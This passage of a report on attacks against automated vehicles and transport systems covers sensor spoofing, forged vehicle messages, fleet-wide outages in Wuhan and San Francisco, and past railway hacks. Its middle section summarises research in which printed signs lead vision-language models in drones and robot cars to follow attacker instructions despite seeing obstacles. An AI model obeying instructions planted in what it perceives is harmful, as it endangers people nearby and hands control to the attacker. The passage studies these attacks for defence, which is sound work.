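A position error of even one meter matters, because a car in the middle of its lane typically has only 0.85 meters to spare on each side. A human driver would follow the painted lane lines, so a false position wouldn't affect their steering.

### When several safeguards fail together

Each safeguard described so far relies on a second source: the next frame, another sensor or a map. Researchers rarely include these sources in their tests. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in Zhang and colleagues' main table, only four were tested against a system with sensor fusion. Any success rate for the other 55 was measured on a weaker system than most self-driving cars have.

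Simplified test software can exaggerate the danger in other ways. In one experiment, researchers placed objects around a parked car so that prediction software expected the car to pull out. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, first smooths each object's path and may skip prediction for an object that is barely moving, in which case the attack would have no prediction to corrupt. Researchers had attacked a type of predictor that Apollo uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane marks.

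The safeguards aren't fully independent, however. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work on physical objects shaped so that cameras and lidar both miss them. They also ran three small experiments on recorded traffic, in which they put errors directly into the data:

- They switched an object's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking software treated these as two different objects and discarded the car's history, and for a while it had no prediction of where the car would go.
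- They delayed the lidar data by one second while the camera images arrived on time. The combined result missed a vehicle 10 meters ahead.
- They shifted the car's own position by less than a meter. Every other road user then seemed to have moved, and the software predicted that one vehicle would accelerate toward the car.

In the second experiment, adding a good sensor to a delayed one didn't fix the error, because the fusion software treated their readings as simultaneous. The position error in the third would also make the car look up the wrong stretch of road on its map. These results show that counting sensors is a poor way to judge a car's safety if the sensors all depend on the same clock or position, though they don't show that an attacker could cause such errors from the roadside.

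Human drivers rely mainly on one sense, sight, but they can see a vehicle 10 meters ahead without knowing their position on a map, and lasers aimed at a lidar don't delay what they see.

### False and missing messages between cars

Adaptive cruise control calculates acceleration from three things:

acceleration = f(own speed, gap to the car ahead, difference in speed)

Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses the car's own sensors to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead. Cars can also send each other their speeds and positions by radio, and an attacker can forge or block those messages. *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (Li, Liu and Yang, 2025) models six such attacks mathematically. In one, messages arrive late or not at all, so the car responds to where its neighbor was a moment ago. In another, the car receives data intended for a different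 car.

In an attack called blinding, false data hides the car directly ahead from a vehicle's cruise control. If each car in a line stays 30 meters behind the next, the cruise control responds instead to the car 60 meters away. The vehicle speeds up to reduce that gap to 30 meters, which would put it where the hidden car is driving.

Li and colleagues simulated the attacks on a ring road, where a disturbance can travel around and come back. They varied how many cars had adaptive cruise control and whether the attacked cars were next to each other. Electric cars kept steadier speeds and gaps than combustion cars and recovered faster, because electric motors and combustion engines respond differently to the same command.

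The equations assume that the attack has worked. Nobody forged a radio message in this study, and the researchers acknowledge that their scenarios may not directly represent real attacks. At least one of the six scenarios, which freezes the speed value inside the cruise control, would probably require a break-in. A driver watching the road would see the gap to the car ahead shrinking and brake, and usually has several seconds to do so because the cars start at similar speeds. A car that compared the messages with its own radar could also detect the shrinking gap and brake.

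Late or lost messages have caused driving errors in a very small-scale physical test, even though the camera images and software were fine. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (Al Islam and El-Wakeel, 2026) describes a small robot that sent camera images to a server and received driving commands back. With a network delay of 100 milliseconds, the robot obeyed all three stop signs on its track. At 150 milliseconds, it missed all three. At 250 milliseconds, or with 5 percent of the data lost, it also left its lane.

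A human driver often needs a full second to react and still stops at stop signs, because the sign is visible well in advance and the driver can plan ahead. The robot had a computer on board, but the software that detected signs and calculated the driving commands ran only on the server. Waymo's description of its cars, which ask remote staff for advice but do the driving themselves, suggests that they wouldn't fail in this way. (Al Islam and El-Wakeel also altered the robot's images, which cut the share of objects it detected from 68 to 15 percent. That attack took place inside the server, so it required a break-in.)

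### Written orders

Vision-language models can help a robot handle situations its designers didn't foresee, such as a handwritten detour sign. They also let people give the robot orders by holding up a sign. Burbano and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Santa Cruz, developed a method for finding sign wording and colors that get such models to follow the sign. They had no access to the inside of the models or the robots.

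The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL, on several tasks. In one, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. In another, a drone had to pick out a police car, and the attackers put false lettering on a civilian car. The driving task used photographs of real traffic. For the last test, the researchers printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot car in a university hallway, where another robot blocked the way. The table gives the share of images for which the model made the choice the attacker wanted. The first three rows cover only images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

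| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof (simulator images) | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car (simulator images) | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving (photographs) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside it | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

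Even without a sign, InternVL made the wrong driving choice in a third of cases, so the sign accounts for only about 18 of its 51 percentage points. For GPT-4o, nearly the whole effect comes from the sign. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, newer models that read even better could be easier to control with signs, unless they are also better at judging which instructions to follow. The study didn't test any of the models that have since replaced these two.

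False signs don't always work. When pedestrians were on a crosswalk, GPT-4o did not follow two plain signs telling it to go. One of them worked after the researchers changed its colors, though they can't fully explain why. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby might not understand what a sign was for.

This attack is unusual because the model can interpret the scene correctly and still do the wrong thing. In the robot test, GPT-4o generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then an instruction to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Adding a second camera or a lidar, or checking repeated frames, wouldn't correct the mistake because the obstacle and the sign are both really there.

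An attentive driver would not drive into people on a crosswalk because of a sign. But Burbano and colleagues object that simply filtering out text would cause other problems, because the car would also ignore written instructions that drivers do obey, such as signs held by road workers.

UC Santa Cruz's news release *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives a success rate of 81.8 percent "on driverless cars," although it also explains that the tests used photographs and a small robot, not a full-size car. The robot percentages also appear to count the model's commands for individual photographs, not collisions. The strongest evidence that a sign can change what a machine physically does comes from a flight simulator, where the drone landed on the safe roof every time without a sign and on the dangerous one in 92 percent of flights with it.

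### Counting collisions instead of misread images

In *Off the Rails* (2026), Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues attacked four planners that use a trained model to turn camera images into a path, and counted simulated collisions directly. Each planner scores a fixed list of possible paths and picks the one with the highest score. If two paths have similar scores, a small change in the image can make the planner pick a dangerous one.

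In one set of tests, the researchers added a printed-looking patch to the image of another vehicle. In the other, they made nearly invisible changes to the whole front camera image. Each figure is the percentage of traffic scenes in which the planner caused a collision.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch | Unaltered camera feed | Altered camera feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
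| GTRS-DP | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 50.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 45.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 25.8 |

The most alarming column, on the far right, shows an attack that requires intercepting the camera's data, which means breaking into the car. An attacker on the street could only use a patch. The patch made collisions about ten times as common for DiffusionDrive but hardly changed the rate for GTRS-DP. It had advantages that a real patch might not have. The researchers had full access to the planners, they pasted the patch into the image by computer, and it covered half of the other vehicle's outline.

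The study also shows that an "attack success rate" can make a patch look more dangerous than it is. By that measure, a random patch succeeded 55 percent of the time against GTRS-DP, but it barely changed the model's collision rate. The attack patch succeeded 61 percent of the time and raised the collision rate by 1.3 percentage points.

Combined scores can hide collisions too. *AD²* (2026) tests attacks in a simulator where each wrong move affects what the car encounters next, which is more realistic than judging separate images. Its driving score is

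driving score = percentage of route completed × penalty factor

Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, so a car that finishes the route but runs someone over scores 100 × 0.5 = 50. A car that stops safely halfway and stays there also scores 50. Collisions need to be counted separately because the same score can result from hitting a pedestrian or merely stranding a passenger.

Even a collision count from a simulator doesn't measure the risk on a real street. The benchmark that Bouzidi and colleagues used replays recorded traffic in which other road users don't react, whereas real drivers might brake or swerve. A strange poster on the back of a vehicle would also give an attentive human driver no reason to hit it. The four planners had no separate check to reject a path that leads into another vehicle. A commercial car may well have one, and if that check doesn't rely on the same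 camera, the same patch would cause fewer crashes than it did here.

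## What happens when the same failure reaches a whole fleet?

A misleading poster on the back of a truck affects only the cars behind it, but a fault in software or a server that a whole fleet shares can affect every car in the fleet. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one fault or attack disables many machines at once because they have something in common.

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. One misjudges a bend, another looks at a phone, and neither mistake makes the next driver's more likely. Ice and fog are exceptions because they affect many drivers at once.

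### The same average, a different worst day

If two fleets each have 1,000 cars, and each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on any given day, both fleets average one crash a day.

In the first fleet, the crashes are independent. Most days have two crashes or fewer, and a day with six or more comes about once in four and a half years. In the second fleet, all 1,000 cars crash together on one day in 1,000, and none crash on the other 999. In the long run, both fleets would have the same number of crashes per million miles. But no city can send 1,000 ambulances in one evening, even if it can easily send one a day.

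If the second fleet were ten times safer, its terrible day would come only once in 10,000 days. It would prevent nine crashes out of ten, which is a very good reason to want it. It would also have about a 69 percent chance of going ten years without a crash, so a clean record is weak evidence that a fleet is safe from common-cause failures. Real fleets lie between these extremes, since some crashes have a shared cause and others don't.

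### A shared flaw and a shared trigger

Vehicles that share faulty software don't have to fail at the same time. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The failures happened one at a time because each car came to roadworks or a police officer on its own route.

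For many cars to fail together, they also need a shared trigger, such as a faulty update, a lost server or a date that the software can't handle. An attacker who has found a way into many cars can wait and then trigger the failure by sending them all the same command at once. An accidental flaw, by contrast, usually shows up in one car first, which gives the company some warning.

### Cars stop on the ring roads of Wuhan

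The clearest example of a fleet failing together comes from Wuhan, China, where Baidu runs its largest robotaxi fleet, with over 1,000 Apollo Go cars, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that police began to receive calls about robotaxis blocking the road at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026. A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That is about a tenth of the local fleet, and it is unclear what the other cars were doing.

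The cars stopped without pulling over, some in the fast lane of an expressway with traffic passing on both sides. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car halted on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue." Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. His trip, normally 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

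Some passengers got help much faster than others. One pressed the emergency button, reached an agent in under 20 seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed it several times and was cut off each time, then called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Baidu hasn't explained the difference, but a support team large enough for scattered breakdowns may have been too small for 100 at once.

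Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Police reported no injuries. As in the German road-works analysis, the drivers coming up behind were best placed to prevent these collisions, and most of them evidently avoided a stationary car at night.

### A cause that nobody has published

The Wuhan police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars' link to Baidu's servers was more likely to have failed than the driving software. A Chinese commentary from July, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and entered their minimal risk condition, which meant stopping where they were. Lu's experience fits that explanation, because his car could still drive off the main carriageway once the emergency system responded.

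In April, a city transport official promised that the findings would become public. But in July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause, and in September FintecDaily reported that Baidu still hadn't. The lost link is a plausible explanation, but no investigator has publicly confirmed it.

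Nobody has reported an attack. The Wuhan case shows what a forced stop would look like, whatever the cause. It doesn't show that an attacker could easily cause one, or what would happen if a fleet received false commands to accelerate or steer. If the lost link was the cause, an attacker could perhaps stop the cars by blocking one central service, without breaking into any of the cars. An attacker could also choose rush hour instead of 9 p.m. and try to keep the service down while the company worked to restore it.

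The outage affected the whole industry. In late April, Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed that China had stopped issuing new permits, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting new trials or expanding to more cities. By July, China was issuing permits again, and the company Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. In October, the carmaker Xpeng said it had received permission to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

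Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan by early August, after about four months. FintecDaily describes this as a cautious partial restart that avoided the busy center, and some users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. On August 18, the service updated its terms of use to list network failures, power failures and hacking as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride.

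### A power cut in San Francisco

Three months before Wuhan, Waymo's cars jammed streets in San Francisco even though their software was working largely as designed. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it may proceed, then waits for the reply.

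Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing with California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

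A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. Suppose, for illustration, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. The backlog grows by 5 a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to join the queue will wait

150 ÷ 20 = 7.5 minutes

Each car that waits at an intersection also holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes that some Waymo cars were blocking others in photographs of the jam. Staff would then have to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

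Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some ordinary traffic delays. After over 96 percent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is almost twice as many cars as Waymo had there, so the figure very probably counts stops. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, which matches the remaining 4 percent of stops.

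A few cars were enough to do serious harm. SFCTA says Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a city official complained at a hearing that police and firefighters were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles."

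Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waiting for confirmation is sensible when one car is unsure about one intersection, but it caused trouble when hundreds of cars did it on the same evening.

San Francisco also shows a weakness in relying on people as a safeguard, because the whole fleet shared the same remote operators. With a driver in every car, each person would have had one intersection to deal with. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there will need less confirmation from operators.

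Nobody attacked anything in San Francisco either. But an attacker might be able to strand robotaxis by creating enough confusing situations on the street to overload the staff, without touching the cars or their servers.

### How many stopped cars would cut Manhattan apart?

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen if an attacker disabled far more cars at once. The cars in their scenario are ordinary ones with a driver and an internet connection. The attacker picks cars at random with respect to position and abruptly stops them where they are. All the other cars try to drive around them.

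The physicists first simulated a three-lane road. In about 85 percent of the runs, traffic stopped completely. In the rest, it kept moving, but more slowly. The runs covered everything from no disabled cars to all of them, so 85 percent isn't the probability that a real attack would stop traffic. Whether traffic stopped depended on the number of disabled cars per kilometer and hardly at all on how many others were still driving.

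The reason is geometric. An ordinary jam builds up gradually behind an obstacle. Here, the disabled cars block the road instantly if one in each lane happens to stop so close to its neighbor that nobody can weave between them. Physicists call this kind of sudden blockage *percolation*. Vivek and colleagues put the critical distance at 14 meters, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. On a road of length L, the chance that two randomly placed cars in neighboring lanes are within that distance s is

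q = (s ÷ L) × (2 − s ÷ L)

With n disabled cars in each lane, the chance of a complete blockage is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − q^(lanes − 1))^(n^lanes)

On a two-lane road 1 kilometer long, q is about 0.028. Six disabled cars in each lane make 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is 1 − 0.972³⁶, or about 64 percent. Twice as many cars make four times as many pairs, so the risk climbs quickly. The formula gives these results for a 1-kilometer road:

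| Disabled cars in each lane | Two lanes | Three lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 12 | 98% | 74% |

A single disabled car blocks a one-lane road. The formula closely matched both the team's simulations and the positions of real cars in US Department of Transportation traffic data.

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. They blocked each street at random with the probability it gave, and checked which intersections were still connected. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometer of lane, the network broke into separate pieces, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. At 20, almost every street was blocked.

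At 7 meters per car, a lane packed bumper to bumper holds about 143 cars per kilometer. Thirteen cars per kilometer is roughly 10 percent of that capacity, or about 30 percent of the cars in medium traffic. Each of the four largest carmakers accounted for about 10 percent of the vehicles registered in New York State. An attack at rush hour on every car from one of them would have had a better than 40 percent chance of fragmenting the city, and an attack on every car from two of them would have had a chance above 95 percent.

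Records of accidents in New York City show at most about 30 at the same time, far below that threshold. Drivers make mistakes independently, which keeps the number of simultaneous accidents low. Nobody has ever disabled thousands of cars at once, so the prediction can't be checked against a real event.

### What the model assumes

The result depends most on the assumption that an attacker can reach every car of a make at the same time. Many older cars have no internet connection, and different models from one maker may not share a flaw. An attacker may also have to break into each car separately, as with the Jeeps.

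The model also assumes that every disabled car stops in its lane and stays there. If the attack leaves the steering and brakes working, as the one on the Jeep's transmission did, a driver can let the car roll to the side if there is room. People can also push a car out of the way on a city street. The assumption fits the driverless cars in Wuhan better than the cars with drivers that the paper is about. On the other hand, the formula understates the disruption by ignoring the queues that build up behind stopped cars. In a separate simulation that included them, traffic slowed well before the network broke apart.

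Present robotaxi fleets are probably too small to disconnect the street network of a city like Manhattan. In simulations with up to about 2,500 disabled cars, over 95 percent of Manhattan's street segments stayed open on average, but in one run with 2,500 cars, over 70 percent of the streets just south of Central Park were blocked. Waymo had 829 cars in the blackout area and 4,488 in the whole country. Makers of ordinary connected cars have far more vehicles in each city, so they could have a much larger common-cause failure than any robotaxi company today.

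### Twenty networks instead of one

Vivek and colleagues propose dividing a city's connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks, each serving 5 percent of the cars, an attacker who broke into one would have less than a 10 percent chance of fragmenting Manhattan. To do more, the attacker would have to break into several at once.

If the fleet of 1,000 cars that crash together is split into 20 groups of 50 that fail independently, each still with a 1 in 1,000 chance per day, the average remains one crash a day. Bad days become more frequent, because some group fails about once every 50 days, but each usually involves 50 cars instead of 1,000, which a city can cope with much more easily.

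The benefit disappears if one attack can still reach every group. If 20 networks use the same password, as Yarbo's mowers did, anyone who knows it can get into all of them. An attacker could also reuse one method on all 20 if they had the same flaw. Real separation may require different keys, different servers and perhaps different software, which costs more and slows repairs when a flaw affects every group.

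### False orders for taxi drivers in Moscow

In 2022, attackers reached many vehicles through one shared system, but the vehicles had drivers. On the morning of September 1, they placed false orders with Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest taxi service, that sent drivers to the Fili area of Moscow. According to a company statement in VOI's *Moscow Traffic Concluding Hackers Call Online Taxis At The Same Time* (2022), several dozen drivers received the orders and the resulting congestion lasted less than an hour.

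The hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility and said it had worked with the IT Army of Ukraine, according to Security Affairs' *Anonymous hacked Yandex taxi causing a massive traffic jam in Moscow* (2022). Yandex did not confirm who carried out the attack. According to National Law Review, the company said it had improved its detection of such attacks and would compensate the drivers.

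The attack worked even though people were driving the taxis. Each order looked like a normal job, so the drivers went to the pickup address. They failed together because they all took instructions from the same app, much as nearly all the drivers in the navigation experiment followed the same false route.

The attack caused a jam and not a pile-up, probably more because of the limits on what the attackers could control than because the cars had drivers. The attackers could choose a destination, but they couldn't operate anyone's brakes or steering. A robotaxi given the same false order would also have driven to Fili, stopping at red lights and keeping its distance from other cars. If the attackers had reached the driving controls, having a driver in the car would have mattered much more.

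The drivers probably made the most difference after they arrived. A driver who finds no passenger and a street full of other taxis can work out that something is wrong, cancel the job and leave by a side street. A robotaxi might wait as long as its software requires, then request help from the same remote staff as all the others. In San Francisco, a queue for remote help like this kept cars standing at intersections. The reports from Moscow don't cover how many drivers gave up early or how they got out, so it is unclear how much they shortened the jam.

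## Who has attacked transport through its computers, and what harm was done?

The false taxi orders in Moscow were deliberate, unlike the stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco, but the jam they caused lasted less than an hour. Most known attacks on transport computers have had similarly minor effects, such as late trains and confused passengers. A 14-year-old boy is the only attacker in the table below known to have injured anybody.

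| Case | Known or suspected attacker | What the attack reached | Who or what acted on it | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trams in Łódź, Poland, 2008 | A 14-year-old boy | Track switches | The switches, under trams with drivers | 12, slight |
| Petrochemical plant, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | An employee of a Russian state institute, according to US prosecutors | Safety controllers | The controllers, which shut the plant down | None |
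| Stations in Iran, 2021 | Disputed | Information boards | Passengers | None |
| Trains in Poland, 2023 | Two men, charged over some of the signals | Emergency brakes | The brakes | None |
| Trains in Taiwan, 2026 | A 23-year-old student, as a suspect | Emergency alarm | Drivers, told to brake by hand | None |

The table includes the Saudi plant, which isn't transport, because its attackers got into equipment whose only job is to prevent accidents, and there is no public report of a criminal or a government doing the same to a vehicle.

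### The tram that turned left

In January 2008, a boy in the Polish city of Łódź modified a television remote control to move the switches on the city's tram tracks. He had trespassed in tram depots to gather information and equipment, according to Dark Reading's *Teenage Hacker Takes Over Polish Tram System* (2008). iTnews' *Teenager hacks Polish tram system* reports that staff suspected outside interference when a driver trying to turn right found the tram veering left. The tram's rear wagon came off the rails and hit a passing tram. Another derailment slightly injured 12 passengers, according to an AFP report that marknewton (2008) copied into a railway forum.

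The number of derailments is uncertain. Dark Reading's headline gives four, but according to the police statement quoted in the article, the boy admitted to switching the tracks three times and derailing one tram.

These trams had drivers, but that made little difference because the rails steer a tram and the driver controls only its speed. A driver who notices a wrong turn can brake, but by then the front wheels are already on the other track. Car engineers would probably rate this situation as very hard to control, even with an alert driver.

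The switches also had no good way to check who had sent a command. Tram crews in Łódź set their own routes with a similar remote control, according to an email that marknewton quotes. Schneier's *Hacking Polish Trams* reproduces a report that blames designers of transport control systems for knowing little about security. Dark Reading describes the boy as playing with the trams "like a giant train set", which suggests that he didn't set out to hurt anyone.

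### False notices at Iranian stations

On July 9, 2021, hackers attacked Iran's railway and posted messages such as "long delayed because of cyberattack" on station boards across the country, along with the phone number of the supreme leader's office, according to Dawn's *Hackers disrupt Iran’s rail service with fake delay messages* (2021). As far as published accounts show, the attack didn't give anyone control of a train.

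SecurityWeek's *Details Emerge on Iranian Railroad Cyberattack* (2021) cites early reports that the attack on Iran's railway delayed or canceled hundreds of services and stranded thousands of passengers. It adds that the intruders had been inside the system for at least a month. But Dissent (2021) pointed out in *Iran’s Rail Service Allegedly Hacked With Fake Delay Messages* that news outlets contradicted each other, so it is hard to say how many trains ran late and how many were only shown as late on the boards.

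The boards only advise passengers. Someone might believe them and go home, but could also check the platform if in doubt. Even if everyone believed them, the station would be crowded and some people would miss their trains.

The attacker's identity is also disputed. Check Point Research's *Indra Hackers Behind Recent Attacks on Iran* traces the intrusion to Indra, a group that presents itself as opposed to the Iranian regime. Check Point thought a government was unlikely to be behind it, given the quality of the tools and the group's social media presence. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. USIP's *Israel-Iran Cyber War, Gas Station Attack* quotes the Iranian general Gholamreza Jalali, who also blamed them for an attack on fuel stations that October, but conceded that "we are still unable to say forensically." Iran blamed the two countries as well for a May 2020 attack on systems that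 regulate traffic at the port of Shahid Rajaei, which hampered operations there for at least three days.

### Two ways to stop a train

Polish trains have a radio emergency stop, and anyone who transmits the right signal on the right frequency sets off the brakes of the trains that receive it. On the night of August 25, 2023, somebody did this in northwestern Poland and delayed more than 20 trains, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland’s train system* (2023). That weekend, some railway radios also played the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin.

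Two days later, three more signals stopped trains in the northeast. Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, in Białystok that day. One was a police officer. The charges covered only the signals in the northeast, so we can't tell from them who sent the ones at the other end of the country.

Nobody was hurt. ASIS International's *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs* calls the incidents nuisance disturbances and cites Wired's estimate that the equipment cost about $30. The Polish security website Niebezpiecznik objected to the word "cyberattack" and preferred "prank," because the sender doesn't have to break into anything. In this report's terms, it was spoofing. A deputy interior minister, however, saw the incidents as an attempt to destabilize Poland before an election, and The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023) reports the security official Stanisław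 Żaryn's allegation that the saboteurs acted in support of Russia.

A false alarm stopped high-speed trains in Taiwan on April 5, 2026. The operator said that the alarm came in at 11:23 p.m., apparently from one of its maintenance radios, and that three trains made emergency stops (Taipei Times, 2026). When controllers contacted the sender, he contradicted himself and then broke off contact. Service resumed at 11:43 after inspections. The company found that none of its radios were missing and went to the police the next day. Police detained a student and radio enthusiast just over three weeks later. heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* gives slightly different figures, with four trains and delays of 48 minutes.

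The Polish signal activated the brakes directly, whereas the Taiwanese alarm, according to heise online, was a signal for the drivers to brake by hand. The attack in Taiwan stopped the trains even though a person had to apply the brakes on each one. The drivers were right to obey, since a false alarm causes a 20-minute delay and ignoring a real one can kill everybody aboard. The airline pilots who followed false collision warnings in the simulator had reasoned in much the same way.

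People did help in Taiwan, but later and in a different place, when a controller spoke to the sender and got answers that made no sense. The conversation couldn't have prevented the stop, but it may have shortened the disruption.

### After the stop

These attacks hurt nobody mainly because the trains stopped, which is usually the safest thing a train can do. Restarting is more dangerous. A high-speed train crashed at Urda, in central Spain, in October 2026, killing 69 people, according to Euronews' *Spain’s transport minister Óscar Puente resigns over Urda train crash* (2026). Reports treat the crash as an accident with no attacker involved.

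DiarioSabemos' *Un operador de Adif autorizó al AVE a avanzar hacia el tren* (2026) gives the minister's account of the incident. A computer fault had led the safety system to stop the trains. The control center in Madrid then allowed one of them to move off despite a red signal and another train ahead.

In this account the automatic system worked correctly and a person overrode it. An attacker who can only stop trains could create the same conditions, with trains stationary on the line and staff under pressure to get them moving. The attacker wouldn't control what happened next, and staff in Poland and Taiwan restarted the trains safely, but the harm from a forced stop includes anything that goes wrong during the recovery.

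### A weakness in American train brakes

In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of a flaw in the radio link between a train's locomotive and a device on its last car. The device reports to the locomotive and can apply the brakes, but it doesn't properly verify who sent a command. According to the warning, quoted in Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, an attacker could cause a sudden stop or "induce brake failure."

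Brake failure would be far worse than anything that happened in Poland, because a train that can't stop has no safe state to fall back on. The warning doesn't estimate how likely brake failure is, and nobody has reported an attack of either kind. GCVE's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol Weak Authentication* (2025), the public record of the flaw, lists exploitation as "none" as of July 11, 2025. It also rates the attack as not automatable, which suggests that an attacker would have to attack trains one at a time.

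The industry had known about the problem for 20 years, according to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. Two decades without a known attack is decent evidence that few people want to attack trains this way, but weaker evidence about the future. Niebezpiecznik wrote that it was surprised nobody had made greater use of the Polish stop signal sooner, given the tension on the country's borders.

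### When the safety system is the target

Large chemical plants have one set of computers that runs the process and a separate set, the safety controllers, that shuts the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malicious software, now known as Triton, on the safety controllers.

The software could have disabled the controllers while they appeared to work normally. Instead, it caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down twice, but nobody was hurt. In an indictment unsealed in 2022, US prosecutors charged Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defense ministry research institute.

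The radio signals in Poland triggered a safety system and caused delays, whereas the attackers who used Triton in Saudi Arabia tried to disable one. Disabling it would have caused no harm until the plant needed it. Operators might not have noticed before then, because a disabled safety controller looks the same as a working one that hasn't had to act.

A mistake in the attackers' software and a design that shut the plant down when its controllers were faulty seem to have prevented something worse. The equivalent in a driverless vehicle would be an attack on its backup system, or on the limiter that keeps its steering from turning too far. A road vehicle could respond to such a fault by stopping, as the plant did.

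### No known injury from a hacked driverless vehicle

As of early December 2026, no hacked driverless vehicle is known to have injured anyone. The closest case is the robot mower that climbed onto the chest of a reporter who had agreed to lie down in front of it.

The most thorough official review is the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a security assessment that EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency published in January. At that point there were no recorded attacks aimed directly at the AI that drives a vehicle. Real incidents involving carmakers' servers had mostly been data thefts or accidental leaks, but researchers had repeatedly shown they could take over cars remotely, as with the Jeep.

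This good record covers few vehicles. A rule of thumb for events that haven't happened yet is that, after *n* vehicle-years without one, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as

3 ÷ n

If all of Waymo's 4,488 cars had driven for a full year without a harmful attack, the rate could still be about 1 in 1,500 per car per year. At that rate, a fleet of a million cars would have almost 700 attacks a year. This estimate also assumes that attacks on different cars are independent, so a year without attacks is even weaker evidence about attacks on software the cars share.

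Some attacks could also go unrecognized. The NIS Cooperation Group expects an attack on the driving AI to be hard to prove or trace because the software is so complex. Even the stoppage in Wuhan, which happened in public, has no published cause.

### Pranksters, extortionists and terrorists

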